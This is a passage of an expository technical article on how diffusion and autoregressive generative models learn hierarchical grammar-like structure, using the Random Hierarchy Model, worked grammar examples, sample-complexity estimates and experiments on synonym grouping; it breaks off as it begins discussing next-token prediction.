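# How diffusion and autoregressive models learn hierarchical, compositional structure

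## What do the two kinds of model learn to predict, and what is a hierarchy in data?

Generative models are neural networks that learn from examples to produce new data of the same kind, such as text, images or molecules. The most widely used ones belong to two families. An *autoregressive model* predicts each token (a word, a fragment of a word, or a patch of an image) from the tokens before it, in a fixed order, and generates data by repeating this prediction. Most large language models work this way. A *diffusion model* learns to restore data from a corrupted copy, and generates data by starting from pure corruption and removing it step by step. Diffusion models first became prominent for images, but they now generate text as well. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes LLaDA, a diffusion model for text with 8 billion parameters, trained on 2.3 trillion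 tokens.

Text and images are both hierarchical, meaning that their parts contain smaller parts. A sentence consists of phrases, and a phrase consists of words. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a picture that contains a face, a body and a background, where the face consists of eyes, ears, nose and mouth, and these consist of edges. Many parts also have substitutes, so "the old dog" can replace "the child" and leave the sentence grammatical. Such data are also compositional, because a limited set of parts can form an enormous number of wholes. A learner that picks up the rules for combining parts can produce valid wholes that it never saw.

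Some researchers think that models learn things from restoring corrupted data that they miss when trained to predict the next token. For example, Nie and colleagues attribute language models' trouble with reasoning in reverse to left-to-right modeling. To test such a claim, we need to know what each kind of training rewards and what exactly counts as structure.

### The autoregressive loss

Write a string of $d$ tokens as $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and let $p$ be the true distribution from which the data come. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of any string into one factor per token:

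$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

An autoregressive model $p_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, supplies an estimate of each factor. Training lowers the average over the data of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{d} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

For "the cat sat", the loss adds up the negative log-probabilities that the model gave to "the" as an opening word, to "cat" after "the", and to "sat" after "the cat". Since the factors multiply to a probability for the whole string, the sum equals the string's negative log-likelihood exactly. Its average splits into two terms:

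$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}}] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_\theta).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the data are, and no model can lower it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}$, measures how far the model's distribution $p_\theta$ is from the true distribution $p$. It is never negative and is zero only when $p_\theta = p$.

### The denoising losses

The designer of every diffusion model fixes in advance a process for corrupting data. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as linking the data to simple noise through a continuous family of intermediate distributions, which the model learns to follow in reverse.

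For images the corruption is usually Gaussian noise. In the simplest version the noisy image is $x_t = x_0 + \sigma_t z$, where $x_0$ is the clean image, $z$ is random noise and $\sigma_t$ grows with the noise level $t$. The network $h_\theta$ guesses the clean image, and training lowers the squared error of the guess:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gauss}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| h_\theta(x_t, t) - x_0 \big\|^2.$$

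Given a rich enough network, the minimizer is the average of all the clean images that could lie behind $x_t$, each weighted by its probability, written $\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t]$. If a pixel is black (0) or white (1) equally often, and noise with $\sigma_t = 0.5$ has moved it to 0.8, the best guess is about 0.77, which is the probability that the pixel was white. An average of this kind may look too blunt to generate sharp images. But *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (2024) sets out a classical result, Tweedie's formula, that turns it into a direction of travel:

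$$\nabla \log p_t(x_t) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t] - x_t}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

The left-hand side, called the *score*, points toward more probable noisy images. A sampler follows it while the noise level falls.

Text consists of discrete symbols, so the corruption has to be discrete too. In a *masked diffusion model* it replaces each token, independently and with probability $t$, by a mask symbol. The network sees what remains and predicts a distribution for every masked position. Nie and colleagues train LLaDA with the loss

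$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x,\,x_t}\Big[\,\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_t)\Big],$$

with $t$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the masks cover "the" and "sat" in "the cat sat", the loss adds the negative log-probabilities of those two words given only "cat" in the middle, and divides by $t$. The division makes up for the small number of masks at low $t$, and it gives the loss a meaning: it is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text that the model would generate. *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* (2024) adds that the ideal predictions depend only on which tokens remain visible, whatever the value of $t$, and that the loss matches that of a model trained to predict tokens in every possible order.

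Other versions replace tokens with random other tokens instead of masks, as in the experiments in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained* (Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues, 2025). Others weight the loss differently. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) divides by the number of masked positions, which has nearly the same effect as dividing by $t$. The standard loss gives each masked token more weight when the string has few masks, but *dQwen3.5* (2026) weights all masked tokens equally, so the value of its loss no longer bounds the likelihood.

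### Both losses have the same optimum

For any one pattern of masks, the masked loss is an ordinary prediction loss, minimized by the true conditional distribution $p(x_i \mid \text{visible tokens})$. A network that is free to treat each pattern separately reaches the minimum for all of them at once. When the pattern masks exactly the tokens from position $i$ onward, the ideal prediction at position $i$ is the ideal next-token prediction, so an ideal masked model contains an ideal autoregressive model. Conversely, an ideal autoregressive model assigns the right probability to every complete string, and these probabilities determine the distribution of any masked token given the visible ones.

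The link to likelihood is less obvious in the Gaussian case, where the training loss is squared error. *Information-Theoretic Diffusion* (2023) shows that the negative log-probability of a data point exactly equals half the squared error of the best possible denoiser on that point, integrated over all signal-to-noise ratios, plus a constant. The best possible denoiser at every noise level therefore determines the data distribution.

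Aharoni and Pfister (2026), in *Conservation Laws for Diffusion Models*, put all of these losses on one scale. The chain rule divides the entropy of a string among its tokens, and the total is the same in whatever order one takes them. The authors show that corruption divides the same total among noise levels:

$$H(X) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial}{\partial \tau}\, H\big(X \mid Y(\tau)\big)\, d\tau,$$

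where $Y(\tau)$ is the string after corruption of strength $\tau$. Masks, random swaps and Gaussian noise all give the same integral, provided that the noise hits each token independently. They describe diffusion as a chain rule along the axis of noise instead of the axis of tokens.

Two losses can share an optimum without having comparable values. In Gaussian denoising, the training target is the particular clean image that was noised, while the ideal target is an average over the many clean images that could have produced the noisy one. Raju and Zhang (2026), in *The Loss Floor of Denoising Score Matching*, prove that this mismatch doesn't change the optimum but adds a constant to the loss that no model can remove. The constant depends on the data, the range of noise and the loss weights, and they give an example where raw losses rank models in the wrong order unless the constant is subtracted.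 Comparing losses is also difficult for text, because an autoregressive loss gives the exact likelihood and a masked loss gives only a bound on the likelihood.

### Four ways to miss structure

According to Nie and colleagues, reaching the shared optimum requires infinite data, a large enough network and optimal training. Under these conditions, both kinds of model learn the full distribution. If one kind misses structure that the other learns, there are four possible causes.

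**Limited data.** A finite training set is consistent with many distributions, so a model has to infer the right one from patterns too strong to be due to chance. The two losses use different patterns in the same examples, so training with one may require more examples than training with the other. *Sample complexity* is the number of examples a model needs to reach a given accuracy.

**Limited capacity.** A finite network can't match every conditional distribution, and the loss determines where it makes errors. An optimizer that doesn't reach the best parameters has a similar effect. Raju and Zhang note that changing how the loss weights different noise levels changes the optimum for a restricted model but not for an unrestricted one.

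Aharoni and Pfister measured how large such effects can be. They trained transformers, the standard architecture of language models, on artificial sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before, so the true entropy could be calculated from a formula. All the networks had the same size, and the alphabets ranged from 8 to 512 symbols. The autoregressive network and those trained with masks or random swaps came close to the true entropy at every alphabet size. The network trained with Gaussian noise overshot it, and by more as the alphabet grew. On text8, a benchmark of English text read letter by letter, masks gave 1.42 bits per character, random swaps 1.51 and Gaussian noise 2.09 (lower is better). On small photographs the ranking changed: Gaussian noise gave 3.24 bits per color value, masks 3.31 and random swaps 3.66. The text and image results rest on a single training run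 for each kind of noise. The artificial sequences have no hidden tree, so the near-tie between autoregressive and masked training on them is little evidence about hierarchy. The experiments do establish that real networks can perform quite differently when trained with losses that share the same ideal optimum.

A loss constrains only a network's outputs, so two networks with identical outputs can store information in different forms. This matters to anyone who reads the activations or reuses them for another task. For example, an ideal autoregressive model's probabilities determine how likely each filling is for a gap in the middle of a paragraph, but the calculation runs over every possible filling. Nothing in the loss makes the network hold the result in its activations.

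An autoregressive model generates one token at a time. If its conditional probabilities are exact, its samples follow the data distribution exactly, but an early mistake stays in the context and can cause errors in later tokens. A masked diffusion model usually fills many positions in one step, but it predicts a separate distribution for each position, which doesn't capture which tokens go together. Aharoni and Pfister point out that these distributions are enough to compute the likelihood, where noise changes by infinitely small amounts, but may not be enough for a sampler that takes steps of finite size. A diffusion model can therefore predict each position's distribution perfectly and still generate invalid data.

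### Grammars as a model of hierarchy

To find out which of these failures occur, researchers need data whose hierarchy they know completely, so they generate it with grammars from formal linguistics. A *context-free grammar* has hidden symbols, visible symbols and rules that each replace one hidden symbol with a string of symbols. A toy grammar of English might contain the rules "sentence → noun phrase, verb phrase" and "noun phrase → the, noun". A derivation starts from a single hidden symbol and applies rules until only visible symbols remain, and the replacements form a tree. "Context-free" means that the choice of rule for a symbol does not depend on its neighbors. A *probabilistic* context-free grammar also gives each rule a probability, and the probability of a derivation is the product of the probabilities of the rules it uses.

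General grammars of this type are hard to learn and analyze. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) states that the standard method for estimating rules from sentences alone is not guaranteed to find the best grammar. Much of the theory therefore uses a simplified family, the *Random Hierarchy Model* (RHM), which Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues introduced to study classification.

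An RHM has $L+1$ levels. The visible tokens form level 0, the root of the tree is level $L$, and the hidden symbols in between and at the root are the *latents*. Each level has its own vocabulary of $v$ symbols. Each latent has $m$ rules, and every rule replaces it by a string of exactly $s$ symbols from the level below. The researcher draws the rules at random once and then keeps them fixed. To generate a datum, one picks a root symbol at random, replaces it by one of its $m$ strings, does the same for each of the resulting symbols, and continues for $L$ rounds. The result has $d = s^L$ tokens. (Papers differ in how they number the levels. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues call the visible tokens level 1, and Parley and colleagues count from the root downward, so that their level $\ell$ is level $L-\ell$ when one counts from the tokens.)

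The $m$ strings that one latent can produce are *synonyms*. Exchanging one for another keeps the datum valid and leaves the rest of the tree unchanged. The rules are also *unambiguous*: no two latents on the same level share a string, so every valid string of $s$ symbols has exactly one possible parent. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) explains that without some condition of this sort, random rules would typically produce nearly independent tokens, and the tree would leave hardly any trace in the data.

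There are $v^s$ conceivable strings of $s$ symbols at each level, and the rules use $mv$ of them. The fraction allowed is

$$f = \frac{mv}{v^s} = \frac{m}{v^{s-1}}.$$

The value of $f$ cannot exceed 1. A generative model has structure to learn only when $f$ is below 1, because at $f = 1$ every string of tokens is valid and equally likely. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues find that the typical squared correlation between tokens on different branches contains a factor of $1-f$, which is zero at $f = 1$.

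The tree has $1 + s + \dots + s^{L-1} = (d-1)/(s-1)$ places where the generator chooses among $m$ rules, plus the choice of root. Since the rules are unambiguous, different choices give different strings, and the number of valid strings is

$$v \cdot m^{(d-1)/(s-1)}.$$

As a share of all $v^d$ strings, that comes to $f^{(d-1)/(s-1)}$.

### A grammar with four tokens

The smallest useful example has $v=3$, $m=2$, $s=2$ and $L=2$. Its tokens are a, b and c, and its level-1 latents are A, B and C. At the top, six pairs of latents are equally likely: AA, BC, AB, CC, BB and CA. Below them the rules are

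- A gives ab or ca
- B gives bb or ac
- C gives cc or ba

Replacing A with ca and B with bb in the pair AB gives the string cabb. The pair can be recovered from the string because only A produces ca and only B produces bb. With six pairs and two choices for each latent, there are $6 \times 2 \times 2 = 24$ valid strings out of $3^4 = 81$ possible ones.

A string can break the rules at either level. The string aabb fails locally because no latent produces aa. The string ccbb is locally valid, since C produces cc and B produces bb, but it breaks the upper rule because CB is not one of the six allowed pairs. Of the 36 strings that obey the lower rules, 12 break the upper one. These 12 are like a text in which every phrase is fine but the sentences make no sense.

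For cabb, an ideal autoregressive model gives c a probability of 1/3, then a 1/2, then b 1/4, and the final b 1. The product, 1/24, is the string's true probability. After the opening ca, the next token is a with probability 1/2, and b or c with probability 1/4 each. The probabilities are the same after ab, because ab and ca both stand for A, and this agreement between contexts allows a network to group synonyms. If the two middle tokens of cabb are masked, three valid strings fit: caab, cabb and ccab. An ideal masked model therefore predicts a with probability 2/3 in each gap, and gives the remaining 1/3 to c in the left gap and b in the right. Both predictions are exact, but a sampler that fills the two gaps at once and independently picks c and b together one time in nine, which produces the invalid string ccbb. Filling one gap first and then predicting the other again avoids this error.

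This grammar has no letter for the root because a model can't tell from the strings alone which top pairs share a root, as Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026) point out in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*. The RHM assigns two of the six top pairs to each of three root symbols, but all six are equally likely whatever the assignment. A generative model can therefore learn only the latents below the root and the list of valid top pairs.

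Synonyms also provide a test of internal representation. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues take the activations $h(x)$ of one layer of a network, exchange synonyms at a chosen level to turn $x$ into $\tilde{x}$, and compare the change with the distance to an unrelated string $y$:

$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h(x) - h(\tilde{x})\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h(x) - h(y)\|^2}.$$

This is the *synonymic sensitivity* of the layer. A value of 0 means the layer produces the same activations for ca as for ab, and so has replaced the pair with something equivalent to the latent A. A value near 1 means swapping synonyms changes the activations as much as switching to a different string.

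### A larger grammar for numbers

Four tokens are too few to show how the resources needed for learning grow. In the small grammar, a generator that knew only the lower rules would still produce a valid string two-thirds of the time. Such a generator would succeed by chance much less often in a grammar with $v=16$, $m=4$, $s=2$ and $L=4$.

| | Meaning | Four-token grammar | Larger grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
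| $v$ | symbols per level | 3 | 16 |
| $m$ | synonyms per latent | 2 | 4 |
| $s$ | children per latent | 2 | 2 |
| $L$ | depth of the tree | 2 | 4 |
| $d = s^L$ | tokens per string | 4 | 16 |
| $f = m/v^{s-1}$ | fraction of pairs allowed | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| $v\,m^{(d-1)/(s-1)}$ | valid strings | 24 | about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ |
| $v^d$ | all strings | 81 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

Only about one string in a billion is valid. A generator that had learned only the lowest-level rules and chose everything else at random would produce a valid string about once in 16,000 attempts. Memorizing a million training examples would cover less than one in 10,000 of the valid strings. So a network that reliably produces new valid strings must have learned the rules at every level.

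### What the Random Hierarchy Model leaves out

The RHM's simplifications make it useful. Favero and colleagues explain that because the tree is fixed and the rules are available, an algorithm called belief propagation can compute the exact probability of any token or latent given a corrupted string. Researchers can then compare a trained network's predictions with these probabilities, which is impossible with English or photographs.

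The fixed tree is the most limiting simplification. Tokens 1 and 2 always belong together, and so do tokens 3 and 4, so a learner never has to work out where a phrase begins or ends. Parley and colleagues call this a central limitation of earlier work, including their own. In their variant, a latent may produce two or three symbols, so a string may have from $2^L$ to $3^L$ tokens. This brings back ambiguity, even though each rule remains unambiguous. For example, the string abc may come from one rule with three symbols, or from a rule for ab followed by a neighbor that starts with c. Their English example is "the complex houses", which reads as a noun phrase until the rest of the sentence shows that "houses" is the verb.

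The RHM also has no recursion. Each level has its own vocabulary, so a latent never contains another copy of itself, whereas an English clause can contain another clause. Its rules are equally likely, while words and constructions in real language differ enormously in frequency. Random rules also nearly always leave correlations between a part and its surroundings, which a learner can use. Parley and colleagues cite an earlier finding that learning becomes virtually impossible for long strings when the rules are chosen to remove the correlations the task depends on. Results on the RHM therefore describe typical hierarchies, and some hierarchies are harder to learn.

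Images, unlike the model's data, tolerate small shifts in the position of their features. A face remains a face when an eye moves by a pixel, but in the four-token grammar, changing one token can turn ca into cb, a pair no latent produces. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (2024) addresses this with a Sparse Random Hierarchy Model, in which informative symbols sit among empty positions and can shift slightly without changing what they stand for.

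## How does a denoising model discover that two parts are interchangeable?

In the four-token grammar, ab and ca are interchangeable because both come from the latent A. The network is trained to predict the original tokens from corrupted versions of strings such as cabb and abbb. Its inputs don't include A, and its loss doesn't refer to groups or trees. However, the hidden symbols leave a statistical trace in the strings, because interchangeable parts appear in the same surroundings.

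### Grouping pairs by their context

Suppose we sort a large number of valid strings by their first two tokens and count how often each letter comes third. The frequencies approach these values:

| First pair | Third token a | Third token b | Third token c | Hidden parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | A |
| ca | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | A |
| bb | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | B |
| ac | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | B |
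| cc | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | C |
| ba | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | C |

The first two rows follow from the top pairs AA and AB, which are the only ones that start with A. The second latent is therefore A or B with equal probability. A string from A starts with a or c, and a string from B starts with b or a, so the third token is a with probability 1/2.

Each row gives a pair's *context vector*, the probability distribution of a symbol elsewhere in the string given that pair. The six pairs have only three different context vectors. A learner that groups pairs with equal vectors recovers {ab, ca}, {bb, ac} and {cc, ba}, the lower rules of the grammar. It doesn't need the last column of the table, and its labels for the groups can be arbitrary.

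A learner that knows the groups can also produce new strings. If it replaces each pair with its group's label, the 24 valid strings reduce to the six valid top pairs. Each top pair stands for four strings, and the learner needs to see only one of them to produce the other three.

Korchinski and colleagues prove that synonyms have identical context vectors in every Random Hierarchy Model. A string $\nu$ of $s$ symbols has only one possible parent $a$, and the choice among the parent's rules has no effect on the rest of the tree. For a symbol $Z$ on another branch, it follows that

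$$P(Z = z \mid \nu) = P(Z = z \mid a),$$

and the right-hand side is the same for all the synonyms of $\nu$.

The converse can fail because different latents can appear in the same contexts. If the six top pairs were AA, AB, BA, BB, CC and CA, then A and B in first position would have the same possible successors, and a model could not use the third token to distinguish bb from ab. Korchinski and colleagues therefore assume that different latents have clearly different context vectors. They support this assumption with a heuristic argument about random rules but do not prove it.

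Favero and colleagues compare the grouping to word2vec, a 2013 method in which a shallow network learns a vector for each word by predicting the words around it. Words with similar neighbors, such as "tea" and "coffee", get similar vectors. Word2vec handles only single words, whereas a learner of a hierarchical grammar has to group strings of tokens, then strings of groups, and so on up the tree. In 2018, before this work on diffusion, Eran Malach and Shai Shalev-Shwartz proposed a classification algorithm that learns a hierarchy by repeated clustering.

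### Why grouping helps a denoiser

These groups are useful to a denoiser because its ideal output often depends only on them. Suppose noise has destroyed the third token of cabb, leaving ca?b. The valid completions are caab and cabb, so the ideal output gives a and b probability 1/2 each. The ideal output for ab?b is the same.

Favero and colleagues make this argument for any string in which noise has hit only the first token. The network then has to learn $\mathbb{E}[x_1 \mid x_2, \dots, x_d]$, the distribution of the first token given all the others, and exchanging synonyms among the other tokens leaves it unchanged. In the larger grammar, with 16 tokens per string, the distribution depends on just four symbols:

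- the second token
- the level-1 latent above tokens 3 and 4
- the level-2 latent above tokens 5 to 8
- the level-3 latent above tokens 9 to 16

The last eight tokens can take 262,144 valid forms, but this prediction depends only on which of 16 latents they represent. In general, the prediction depends on $(s-1)L$ symbols, while the string has $s^L$ tokens. A network that computes the latents therefore has a much simpler function to learn.

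When the noise replaces tokens with random others, as in the experiments of Favero and colleagues, the argument is exact only at low noise. One replacement can turn cc or ba, which both come from C, into ca, or turn bb or ac, which both come from B, into ab. At moderate noise, a visible ca is therefore weak evidence for C and a visible ab is weak evidence for B, so an ideal denoiser treats them slightly differently. Replaced tokens are also not marked, so the network must also infer which tokens are wrong. Masking avoids both problems because visible tokens are always correct. Exchanging a fully visible pair for its synonym then never changes the ideal predictions for tokens outside the pair, at any noise level.

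### How many examples does grouping take?

Synonyms have identical context vectors only in the full distribution. In a finite sample, ab and ca will have slightly different frequencies by chance, and so will pairs from different latents. Favero and colleagues estimate how much data is needed by finding the sample size at which the real differences become larger than the accidental ones.

The real differences show up as correlations between a token $x_1$ and a string $T$ of $s$ symbols on another branch:

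$$C(\mu, \nu) = P(x_1 = \mu,\, T = \nu) - P(x_1 = \mu)\,P(T = \nu).$$

This correlation is zero if the token and the string are independent. In the four-token grammar, the first pair is ca and the third token is a with probability 1/12. Independence would give 1/18, so the correlation is 1/36. For ca followed by b or c, the correlation is −1/72 each. The pair ab has the same correlations with the third token.

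Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, calculated the typical size of this correlation for a token and the nearest string on another branch. Averaged over random grammars with many symbols and rules, its square is

$$\langle C^2 \rangle \simeq \frac{1-f}{v^3 m^4},$$

where $f$ is the fraction of strings that the rules allow. The formula is meant for large $v$ and $m$, but it is not far off even for the four-token grammar, where it gives a typical correlation of 0.028 and the actual root mean square is 0.020.

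This correlation is enough to group strings of tokens into level-1 latents. To find level-2 latents, the learner has to group strings of level-1 latents, and their nearest token on another branch is one step further away in the tree. The extra step passes through another latent, $\mu_1$, and the new correlation is an average over its possible values:

$$C_{\text{far}}(\mu, \nu) = \sum_{\mu_1} p(\mu \mid \mu_1)\, C_{\text{near}}(\mu_1, \nu).$$

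Here $p(\mu \mid \mu_1)$ is the probability that $\mu_1$ produces a string with $\mu$ in the relevant position. $C_{\text{near}}$ is the correlation in a tree without its bottom level, which is itself a Random Hierarchy Model. Each latent has $m$ random rules whose contributions partly cancel, as in any average of unrelated numbers. The mean square therefore falls by a factor of about $m$, and the typical correlation by $\sqrt{m}$. Repeating the step gives the size of the correlation that reveals latents at level $k$:

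$$C_k \simeq \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{v^3 m^{k+3}}}.$$

The accidental differences are easier to estimate. With $v$ possible tokens and $vm$ valid strings, each combination of a token and a string has a probability of about $1/(v^2 m)$. In a sample of $P$ examples, its observed frequency fluctuates by about $(v^2 m P)^{-1/2}$. The same estimate holds at every level of the tree, because every level has $vm$ valid strings, but only if the learner has already found the latents below. In the larger grammar, a learner that hadn't found the level-1 latents would have to count 1,024 sequences of four tokens instead of 64 pairs of latents, and each sequence would be much rarer than a pair.

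The signal equals the noise when

$$P_k \simeq \frac{v\, m^{k+2}}{1-f}.$$

Favero's doctoral thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), includes the factor $1/(1-f)$ for each level. This factor grows without limit as $f$ approaches 1, and it is usually left out when only the scaling matters. Korchinski and colleagues give a simple way to remember the exponent. It is the number of rules on the path from the string to the token, and each unknown rule multiplies the data needed by $m$. For ca and the third token in cabb, the path contains the three rules that produce ca, AB, and bb.

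The highest latents that a generative model can learn are at level $L-1$, just below the root. The whole grammar therefore takes about $v m^{L+1}$ examples. For the larger grammar, the estimates are:

| Latents | Tokens under each | Examples, $v m^{k+2}$ | With the factor $1/(1-f)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 2 | 1,024 | 1,365 |
| Level 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 5,461 |
| Level 3 | 8 | 16,384 | 21,845 |

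Producing valid pairs of tokens takes less data than any of these, because the network can memorize the 64 pairs that the rules allow. About $vm$ examples are enough for that.

The signal starts to emerge at these sample sizes, and a reliable grouping may take several times more examples. For the four-token grammar, the formula gives 72 examples. Each opening pair then appears about 12 times, so the estimated probability that *a* follows *ca* has a standard error of about 0.14. The context vectors of A and B differ by 0.25 at that letter, so mistakes would still be common. With 720 examples, the standard error would be below 0.05.

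The necessary data grows only as a power of the string length. Since $d = s^L$, the factor $m^L$ equals $d^{\log m/\log s}$, which is $d^2$ in the larger grammar, so doubling the string length multiplies the necessary data by four. Cagnetta and Wyart contrast this with a learner that counts complete contexts and ignores the hidden symbols, which has to see practically every valid string. The number of valid strings grows exponentially with length. The larger grammar has about 17 billion, a million times the estimate of 16,384.

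The argument so far covers only the data. Favero and colleagues explicitly assume that a U-Net, the type of network they train, learns the rules at a given level when the corresponding correlations become detectable. Cagnetta and Wyart acknowledge that no proof at the time connected this strategy to deep networks trained by gradient descent. Korchinski and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Ren and colleagues that covers many steps of gradient descent, but it is for classification, where every training string is labeled with its root. For denoising, the evidence that networks learn at the predicted point comes from experiments.

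### Diffusion models trained on random grammars

Favero and colleagues trained U-Nets as diffusion models on strings from randomly drawn grammars. The first half of a U-Net shortens the string at each layer, and the second half expands it again. Direct connections link layers of the same length, letting details bypass the shortened versions. Each half had $L$ blocks, and each layer had 8,192 channels, enough for the network to memorize its training set. They corrupted the strings by replacing tokens with random others, using 1,000 noise levels. They stopped training when the loss on unseen strings stopped improving, and checked that the models weren't just copying training strings.

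They then generated 1,024 strings from each model and measured the share that obeyed the rules at each level. With few training examples, the strings obeyed only the lowest rules. As the training set grew, they came to obey the higher rules too, one level after another. In the four-token grammar, a model trained on an intermediate amount of data makes errors like ccbb, which breaks only the upper rule. The model learned the rules in the same order when it was trained on fresh strings at every step instead of a fixed training set.

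To obey the rules at level $\ell$, a model needs the latents at level $\ell-1$, so the theory predicts that the amount of training data required grows as $m^{\ell+1}$, where $m$ is the number of synonyms. The accuracy curves for the different levels agreed with this. Favero and colleagues also fixed the depth at $L=2$, varied $m$, and recorded the training set size at which half of the generated strings obeyed the top-level rules. This size grew roughly as $m^3$, as predicted, so doubling the number of synonyms required about eight times as many examples. Using a different threshold did not affect the scaling.

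The generated strings also had the expected statistics. Models trained on little data produced correlations only between nearby tokens, and these extended over longer distances as the training set grew. At about 100,000 examples, they followed the theoretical decay with distance. (The same paper reports a similar progression from local to global coherence in models of web text and photographs.)

The exponents could match even if the predicted number of examples were wrong. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) tested the number itself with $v=16$, $m=4$, $s=2$ and $L=3$, for which the predicted requirement is 4,096 examples, one sixty-fourth of the 262,144 valid strings. They trained models on 256, 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 examples. With the two smaller sets, the models produced valid strings only after they had begun to copy training examples, whereas with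 the two larger sets, more than 85% of the generated strings were valid before copying began. The prediction was therefore about right without any adjustment, although the experiment only places the threshold somewhere between 1,024 and 4,096 examples.

In the same study, a model trained on 1,024 examples from a grammar with $m=3$ and $L=5$ learned the lowest rules but never learned those at levels 4 and 5. The formula gives about 430 examples for the rules at level 2, 1,300 for level 3, 3,900 for level 4 and 11,700 for level 5, so the model had too little data for the upper levels. Its errors at levels 4 and 5 fell only when it started to reproduce its training set. Until then, two models trained on separate sets of strings gave nearly the same outputs, which suggests that both had learned the grammar rather than the peculiarities of their own examples.

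These results depend on stopping training before the model begins to copy its training examples. A diffusion model that minimized its training loss perfectly would generate only those examples. Copying begins after a number of steps proportional to the size of the training set, while the number of steps needed to learn the rules depends on the grammar. A larger training set therefore leaves more time in which the model generates new, valid strings.

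The U-Net's architecture supplies the shape of the tree, so the network has to learn only the rules, an advantage that a learner of real language lacks. Each filter reads exactly $s$ tokens and then moves on by $s$, so in a grammar of pairs the first layer reads tokens 1 and 2 together, then 3 and 4, and never 2 and 3. Favero and colleagues expect other networks to need similar amounts of data if they are deep enough. Korchinski and colleagues found some support for this when they trained a transformer to fill in the 15% of tokens that were masked, on grammars with $v=16$, $s=2$, $L=4$ and between 3 and 7 synonyms. The amount of data needed again grew as $m^{L+1}$. They ran each setting once, and they measured success by whether a small classifier could read the root symbol from the transformer's activations, not by whether the transformer could generate valid strings.

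### Evidence of grouping inside the network

A network could need the predicted amount of data without grouping anything, so Favero and colleagues looked for more specific signs of grouping. They first compared the U-Net with an explicit grouping procedure, which calculates the average context vector of each string of $s$ symbols from the training data and applies k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts vectors into a chosen number of clusters. The amount of data this procedure needed grew as $m^3$ at depth 2 and $m^4$ at depth 3, in line with the theory. It needed less data when the context was all $s$ tokens of a neighboring string than when it was a single token, and at depth 2 this lower requirement was closer to the U-Net's.

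The match suggests that the U-Net uses the statistical dependencies that synonyms share and draws on more than one token of context. The evidence is indirect, though, because any method that relies on the same weak correlations would need a similar amount of data.

Swapping synonyms is a more direct test. Favero and colleagues measured each layer's synonymic sensitivity, which is close to 0 when a swap barely changes the layer's activations. As the training set grew, the layers in the first half of the U-Net stopped responding to swaps, beginning with the lowest-level synonyms. In the second half, sensitivity gradually rose again in layers closer to the output. This makes sense because the network has to output particular tokens, and the fact that a pair stands for A doesn't determine whether the pair is ab or ca.

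The models also began to obey the rules at level $\ell$ at about the training-set size where their activations stopped changing when one synonym replaced another one level below, which fits the theory. This is good evidence that the network represents synonyms alike when it generates valid strings. It doesn't prove that representing them alike causes the valid strings, since the experiment didn't disrupt that representation and observe the effect.

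A small calculation shows how training could produce such groups. Favero and colleagues consider a network with a single layer that predicts a token from the $s$ tokens before it. The input is a code for the whole string, so in the four-token grammar there are six codes, one for each valid pair. The weights start at the logarithm of each token's overall frequency, which means that the network initially ignores its input. After one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the weight from string $\nu$ to token $\mu$ is

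$$W_{\mu\nu} = \log \hat{P}(\mu) + \eta\, \hat{C}(\mu, \nu),$$

where the hats mark quantities estimated from the training data. With plenty of data, the weights from ca increase by $\eta/36$ for a and decrease by $\eta/72$ for b and c. The weights from ab change by the same amounts. After a single step, the network gives identical outputs for the two synonyms and different outputs for pairs from B or C.

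The proof covers a much simpler case than the U-Net. It considers one layer, one step of training and the lowest latents, with an input code that already treats each pair as a unit. The calculation also contains no noise. The task is to predict a token from the tokens just before it, as an autoregressive model does, so the proof doesn't show that denoising has an advantage. The loss of sensitivity to synonyms isn't unique to diffusion either, since Cagnetta and Wyart observed it in networks trained only to predict the last token of a string. The experiments show that denoising can uncover the hierarchy of a random grammar, but showing that it does so better than other objectives requires a direct comparison.

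## Does next-token prediction learn the same hierarchy?

The grouping theory of denoising builds on earlier work on predicting text from left to right. In 2024, Cagnetta and Wyart asked how many examples a network needs to learn a random grammar this way. They simplified the problem to *last-token prediction*, in which the network reads all but the last token of a string and predicts that token. For example, given cab in the four-token grammar, it should predict b.

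### More data makes more of the context usable

In the larger grammar, token 15 has the same level-1 parent as token 16, the last one. Tokens 13 and 14 share only a level-2 latent with token 16, and tokens 1 to 8 share only the root. The typical correlation between the last token and another token depends on the level $\ell$ of their lowest common latent:

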